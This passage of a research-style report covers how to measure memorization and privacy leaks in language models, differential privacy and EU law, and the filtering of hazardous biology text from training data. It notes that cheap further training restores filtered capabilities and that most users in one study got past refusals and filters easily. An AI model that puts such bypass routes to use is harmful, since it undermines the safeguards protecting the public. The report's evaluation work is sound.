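The original model got 82 names right in the second test without having seen the records. Without the first column, a tester might report the fine-tuned model's 71 correct names as leaks. Supplying the first letter did reveal a difference between the models, but it arose because the fine-tuned model produced the same few names more often. Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave an average of 46 hits instead of 91, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

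Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found much more. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to diagnose patients, using 10,000 hospital records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and deliberately left the identifying details in. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 details that matched the patient's record, almost one for every three outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Only 0.2% to 5.5% of outputs contained a 50-token copy, depending on the length of the prompt. The count of identifying details covers only the fine-tuned model, not the original Llama 3, so some of the ages and dates may be guesses or repeats from the prompt.

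Li and colleagues also read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records. They found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of alcohol use. A hospital that relied on such software to clean its records before training would therefore leave some of this information in.

Memorization of a diagnosis is harder to judge than memorization of a name, because a good medical model should be able to infer a diagnosis. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied EHRMamba2, which predicts the next codes in a patient's record. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis and counted the model as flagging a patient if the diagnosis appeared in over 30% of its continuations. Given only a patient's age, the model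 flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes, it flagged 162 patients for substance abuse, and 58% of them had such a diagnosis, compared with about 7% of all patients.

Much of this could be sound medical inference. One prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. To test for memorization, the researchers reran suspicious prompts with different ages. If a prediction had depended on one exact age, the model might have been recalling an individual. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. This check is easy to run but can miss memorization, since a model might recognise a patient from the other codes. Comparing the model with one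 trained without that patient's data would be more reliable.

### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues had already proposed a measure with a built-in allowance for guessing in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The developer draws a secret at random from a known set of possibilities, such as all four-digit codes, and plants it in the training data. After training, the developer ranks every possible secret by the probability the model gives it. The measure, called exposure, is

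exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, and log₂(10,000) is 13.3. If the planted code ranks 40th, its exposure is 13.3 − log₂(40), or 8 bits. If it ranks first, its exposure is the maximum, 13.3 bits. A code ranked 5,000th has an exposure of one bit, which is about what we would expect if the model had learned nothing. Because the code was drawn at random, we know the false-positive rate exactly. A code the model never saw has a 0.4% chance of ranking 40th or better.

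OpenAI's experiment with bank customers' codes used the same kind of ranking. Codes that the team had blacked out in the questions reached a median exposure of 13.3 bits after 16 copies, while codes left visible were still at about 1.2 bits after 64 copies. Ranking every possibility takes too long for longer secrets, such as nine-digit numbers, so Carlini and colleagues estimated the rank from a sample.

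Exposure is useful for comparing training methods, since a developer can plant the same kinds of secrets each time. It can also detect partial memorization long before the secret appears in any output. But it measures the risk to planted secrets, which differ from real details. Some diagnoses are far more common than others, so a real diagnosis may rank high only because the model has learned that it is common. The exposure of a code planted four times is also a poor guide to the risk for a real phone number that occurs in 60 emails.

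### A guarantee instead of an estimate

All these tests can miss a leak if the tester uses the wrong prompt. Differential privacy instead limits, during training, how much any attack can gain from one unit of data, such as a document or everything about one person. Let M be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a single unit. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of models that training might produce,

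P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because of that unit. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, often one in 100,000 or less.

The definition covers every possible attack. Let S be the set of models from which an attacker would obtain a woman's access code. The inequality then limits the attacker's chance of success, whatever the attacker already knows and however many queries the attacker makes. If that chance would be one in 10,000 with a model trained without her data, the limits are as follows, ignoring δ.

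| ε | Highest possible chance of success with her data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 6 | 4% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | Practically no limit |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually succeed much less often. The guarantee is weaker for details that are easy to guess. If someone could guess a diagnosis correctly 30% of the time without the patient's data, an ε of 2 would allow them to be right up to about 90% of the time with it. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns, such as the link between low immune cell counts and HIV, because the model can learn those from other patients' data.

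Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy that protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A phone number that occurs in only one sequence gets this full protection. If the number occurs in ten sequences, ε can be as high as 20, which means its presence could make an output up to about 485 million times more likely, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. Someone who appears on hundreds of web pages gets no useful guarantee for their information as a whole.

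Training with differential privacy makes a model less capable. The training software caps how much each sequence can change the weights and then adds random noise, which also hides some of what the model should learn. Google compares VaultGemma's abilities with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

How much differential privacy lowers quality in fine-tuning varies widely with the task. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with differential privacy at an ε of 6. The quality score for follow-up plans fell from 0.715 to 0.699, but the score for extracting information from a small set of pathology reports fell from 0.86 to 0.55.

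With 32 attempts per prompt, the original model produced 82 correct names, the ordinarily fine-tuned model produced 71, and the privately trained model produced 91. That last count doesn't necessarily mean the protection failed, because differential privacy limits what the records add to an attacker's chances and can't remove names that the model could guess before fine-tuning.

### Whether a model holds personal data

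EU privacy law covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should decide case by case, and the evidence can include how well the model resists known attacks.

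This test rightly depends on what people could realistically do. But the opinion does not say how low a probability has to be to count as insignificant, or how to allow for lucky guesses.

In a discussion paper of July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued instead that a large language model contains no personal data, because it stores only fragments of words and mathematical relations between them. On this view, a model's outputs can be personal data, but storing the model does not involve processing any. This view is hard to reconcile, as a general rule, with the Enron results. GPT-J wrote hundreds of real addresses in reply to a blank header, and any that were too irregular to guess must have come from its weights. The Hamburg view is more plausible for the many people whose details occur only once in a large corpus.

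A third view is that the answer depends on who holds the model. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a relative approach to whether a person is identifiable. The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same dataset can therefore be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* argues that the ruling helps companies that train AI on other organisations' data and cannot identify the people in it. That argument concerns the training data, but similar reasoning could apply to a model's weights. A hospital that still has its patients' letters could prompt the model with them, but an outside company with the same model could not.

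The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted this relative approach in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), information can be anonymous either because it does not relate to an individual or because nobody can identify the individual it concerns. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026. At the same meeting, the board also adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) from Malta's regulator, the IDPC.

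The legal definition may also change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it to match the Court's ruling. National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the board and the EU's data protection supervisor expressed "marked unease" about the proposal.

### A measure for the people most at risk

For a privacy decision, the tester should estimate how much the model raises the chance that someone learns a particular detail about a particular person. The tester must state what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker makes, and should report the estimate separately for the people most at risk. For example, a hospital might train a model on letters about 10,000 patients and want to know whether it reveals their phone numbers. The attacker can work out the first six digits from a patient's address and can check 100 of the 10,000 possible combinations for the last four, so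 the chance of success without the model is 1%.

| Patients | What the attacker has | Success without the model | Success with the model | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Name and address | 1% | 1% | None |
| All 10,000 | Also a letter with the number blacked out | 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| The 100 with the most letters | Also a letter with the number blacked out | 1% | 21% | 20 percentage points |

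The average added risk of 0.2 percentage points comes entirely from 100 patients, for whom the model makes success 21 times as likely. The hospital could remove their numbers from the letters and retrain the model, but it would have no reason to if it saw only the average.

When the secret is a string of random digits, the chance of guessing it without the model is easy to calculate. For a name or a diagnosis, the tester can estimate that chance with a second model trained without the tested patients, who are preferably chosen by coin flip, as in the OLMo experiment. The second model would also infer HIV from a low immune cell count, so that inference would not be counted as memorization. The same approach works when the sensitive fact is that someone was in the training data. If a model was trained only on data from an HIV clinic's patients, successful membership inference reveals a person's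 diagnosis without extracting any text.

The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, for example by number of letters or rarity of diagnosis. If the tester instead picks the 100 patients with the most successful attacks, some will be there by luck and the added risk will look too high. A good result for a small group also gives limited reassurance, since the true success rate could still be as high as 3% even if the attack fails for all 100 patients.

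The test should assume an attacker whose knowledge and number of attempts are reasonably likely under the board's opinion. A public chatbot with a query limit needs a different test from an open-weight model, whose users can make as many attempts as they can afford. An attack's success rate gives only a lower estimate of the risk, since a better attack may exist. Differential privacy gives an upper limit on that risk. If the hospital protected each patient's letters as one unit with an ε of 2, no attack with these 100 attempts could have more than about a 7.4% chance of finding any one patient's number.

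## What a decision about dangerous training content needs to know

A developer may worry that training on text about biological weapons or computer attacks will make its model dangerous, and must decide whether to remove that text. A memorization rate is even less help with this decision than with privacy. A model that explains a hazardous procedure in its own words is as dangerous as one that quotes it. A model can also reveal the procedure in pieces over several answers, or combine facts from documents that are harmless on their own. It may also learn a general skill, such as troubleshooting experiments, and apply it to problems that no document describes. A test for 50-token copies would miss all of this. It would also count a recited abstract from a virology journal as memorized, although anyone can read it online.

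*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions a harmless example of learning from fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, a few of which contained short French phrases, and the model picked up some basic French. A search for copied French sentences would not have measured that ability.

The developer needs to know how much training on the dangerous documents increases the model's capabilities, and how much the deployed system lets a user do that they couldn't do otherwise. These can differ widely because a model may refuse to share what it learned from the documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them may still find them through a web search.

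### Training without the documents

To find out what the documents contribute, researchers train one model with them and one without. The design is the same as for measuring counterfactual memorization, except that researchers compare what the models can do instead of how well they predict a text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the whole corpus. For the others, software flagged documents containing at least two specialist terms from a list that a language model had compiled from research papers related to biological weapons. The strict filter deleted every flagged document, or 8% to 9% of the total. The looser filter ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those labeled safe. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the compute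 used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, called cloze, never shows the model the options together. It scores each answer separately by its probability and takes the highest-scoring one as the model's choice.

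| Filter in the main training stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability. Its measured effect on hazardous knowledge depends on the test. Strict filtering removed about 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version and all of it on the cloze version.

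At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a model that they describe only as medium-sized, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They call this a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 percentage points better than guessing and lost a third of that. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, and knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

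accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 25%

By this formula, the model learned about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. Because it learned so few even without filtering, the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise learn most of the answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier doesn't always filter well. Their most accurate classifier on sample documents was a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added a prompted classifier as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. A developer therefore has to train a model to find out whether a filter works.

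Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. When only words and phrases were removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained without the medical words and phrases also did little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their written answers scored at most a tenth as high for correctness. The written answers are good evidence that these models lacked the knowledge itself and weren't just worse at multiple choice.

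Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of commercial models. But medicine is a much broader subject than weapons, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because developers publish so little. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the training data of an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers mentioned such filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had judged the result.

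### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has an open-weight model can train it further on a subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 305 million tokens from papers on the filtered topics. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection from those methods but did not affect the filtered models.

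In absolute terms, the protection is still cheap to remove. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing the test, and collecting papers that are already public should cost much less.

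Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using documents that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. The researchers note that a person who can supply the right document could also read it without the model. The danger then depends on how much the model helps the person understand and apply the document.

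Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.12, while its performance on other proteins stayed the same. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of what was lost and cost under $80. The researchers stress that they measured ability on viral proteins, and that nobody has a reliable way to convert such scores into a risk of harm.

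One of their experiments shows how much the choice of comparison matters. They trained the filtered model further on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, and its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. When both models had the extra training, the gap between them was only about a fifth smaller than before. A tester therefore has to give both models the same extra training to measure what the removed proteins contribute.

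Many released models have no unfiltered version to compare against. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compares Evo 2 before and after further training on such viruses. This comparison can show whether the ability to model these viruses is easy to add, but not how much of it the original filtering removed.

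Another approach leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to control its use. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes placing a special marker before hazardous sentences during training. The resulting models did poorly on a hazardous-knowledge test while keeping 93% of their score on a general one. But Chen and colleagues object to such methods because the model still learns the harmful material, and a user may manage to extract it. A low test score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model trained with markers than for one that never saw the text.

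### From test scores to real help

A model's score can rise without the model learning any dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on documents deliberately filled with false biology, and the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological terms, which helped them exploit clues in the questions.

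Even when a model's high score reflects real knowledge, it doesn't show that a beginner could use that knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether leading models could help people with little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that mimic the steps of producing a virus. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the models.

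Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, but people with models got further on many individual steps. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible both with no benefit and with models more than doubling the chance of success.

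The result is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) add that inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

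Models helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A model's own score did not reliably predict how well people did with it. On a molecular biology test, people with models scored 25%, well below the 49% that the best model scored alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

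On one virology task, both groups received the published paper the task was based on, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. People with models scored 53%, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper already gave everyone the most important help. Mistakes in the instructions make this result less certain, but it illustrates why a test should give both groups good public sources.

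Both studies compared people who could use a model with people who couldn't. They didn't compare models trained with and without hazardous text, so we can't tell how much of the help came from that text and how much came from the models' general ability.

### When a rare answer matters

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question once in 100 attempts. Someone who can check answers easily, for example by running a program to see if it works, has a 99.3% chance of finding a right one within 500 attempts. Someone who can't check will have about five right answers among the 500, and a 1% chance of picking one of those five at random. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

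Users often can't tell when their answers are wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants who used models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

Mistakes also add up over a long task. In the next table, a user needs correct advice for each of ten steps, and the chance of a mistake is the same at each step.

| Correct answers per step | All ten correct, if the user can't spot mistakes | All ten correct, if the user spots mistakes and can ask once more |
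|---|---|---|
| 95% (trained with the content) | 60% | 98% |
| 80% (trained without it) | 11% | 66% |

A difference of 15 percentage points per question becomes 49 points for users who can't spot mistakes and about 31 for those who can. A modest change in a test score can therefore greatly change what someone achieves, though it may make hardly any difference if the task depends mainly on equipment or practical skill.

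A single success by anyone is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to consider all users together. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. An output too rare to help one person much can still matter if many people try.

### A measure of added danger

The developer should measure how much the content raises the chance that someone completes a harmful task, and give more weight to worse tasks:

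added danger = the sum, over all tasks, of severity × (success rate with the content − success rate without it)

Both rates are for people using a model, and the two models differ only in whether their training data included the content. Everyone also has good public sources, so help that they could have found elsewhere raises both rates and cancels out. A third group with public sources but no model shows how much the model helps overall. The results for three invented tasks might look like this:

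| Task | Severity | Public sources only | With a model trained without the content | With a model trained on the content | Severity × difference made by the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| B | 10 | 5% | 20% | 22% | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 |

The content makes the biggest difference to success on task A, but task C accounts for most of the added danger. On task B, the model raises success by 17 percentage points, but only two of those come from the content. Filtering it out would leave the other 15, so the developer would need other safeguards for that task.

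The severity weights are judgements, so developers should publish the success rates separately to let others apply their own weights. The rates for the worst tasks are also very hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, a tester would need about 39,000 attempts with each model. Testers can't run a trial of that size with people, and they shouldn't run one on a task that is actually dangerous, so they have to use harmless stand-ins and measure success on individual steps. This makes the final estimate less certain.

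Testers should try hard to get the best results from both models, using expert prompts, repeated attempts, search tools and further training on related material. They should then train both models on the removed documents and repeat the test to see how long the protection lasts. If $80 of training eliminates the difference, as it nearly did for the protein models, filtering the data of an open-weight model mainly protects against people who can't find the documents or don't know how to train a model. The difference before such training matters more when people can use the model only through a chatbot and can't change its weights.

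The main cost is the second training run. A developer can compare smaller models instead, but must assume that the results hold for the full-sized one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way to avoid the second run, which is to train a model so that its knowledge of a subject such as virology or cybersecurity collects in a separate module. Removing the module gives roughly the model that filtered data would have produced, so one training run could supply both models for the comparison.

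Measuring what users can get from the deployed system requires another trial, with its refusals and filters switched on. Those safeguards may achieve little, since about 90% of the participants with models in Zhang and colleagues' study gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Where an exact copy matters

A verbatim test is right for passwords and encryption keys. A key is useless if one character is wrong, it can't be paraphrased, and a model can't guess it through general skill. Even rare outputs are dangerous because an attacker can check a key by trying it. Planting random keys in the training data and measuring their exposure would warn the developer earlier.

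Genetic sequences are less clear-cut. Exactness often matters, and the models in Hong and colleagues' trial frequently gave wrong sequences, which a beginner may not notice. But some changes to a sequence don't affect what it does, so an exact-match test can miss a usable copy. And if the sequence is in a public database, a perfect copy gives the user nothing they couldn't find there.

A verbatim test can also show that a filter failed. If a model completes a long, distinctive passage from a document that the developer meant to remove, and can't do the same for similar unseen text, a copy probably remained in the training data. The filter may still have failed if the model can't complete the passage, because the model could have learned the same facts from a document with different wording.
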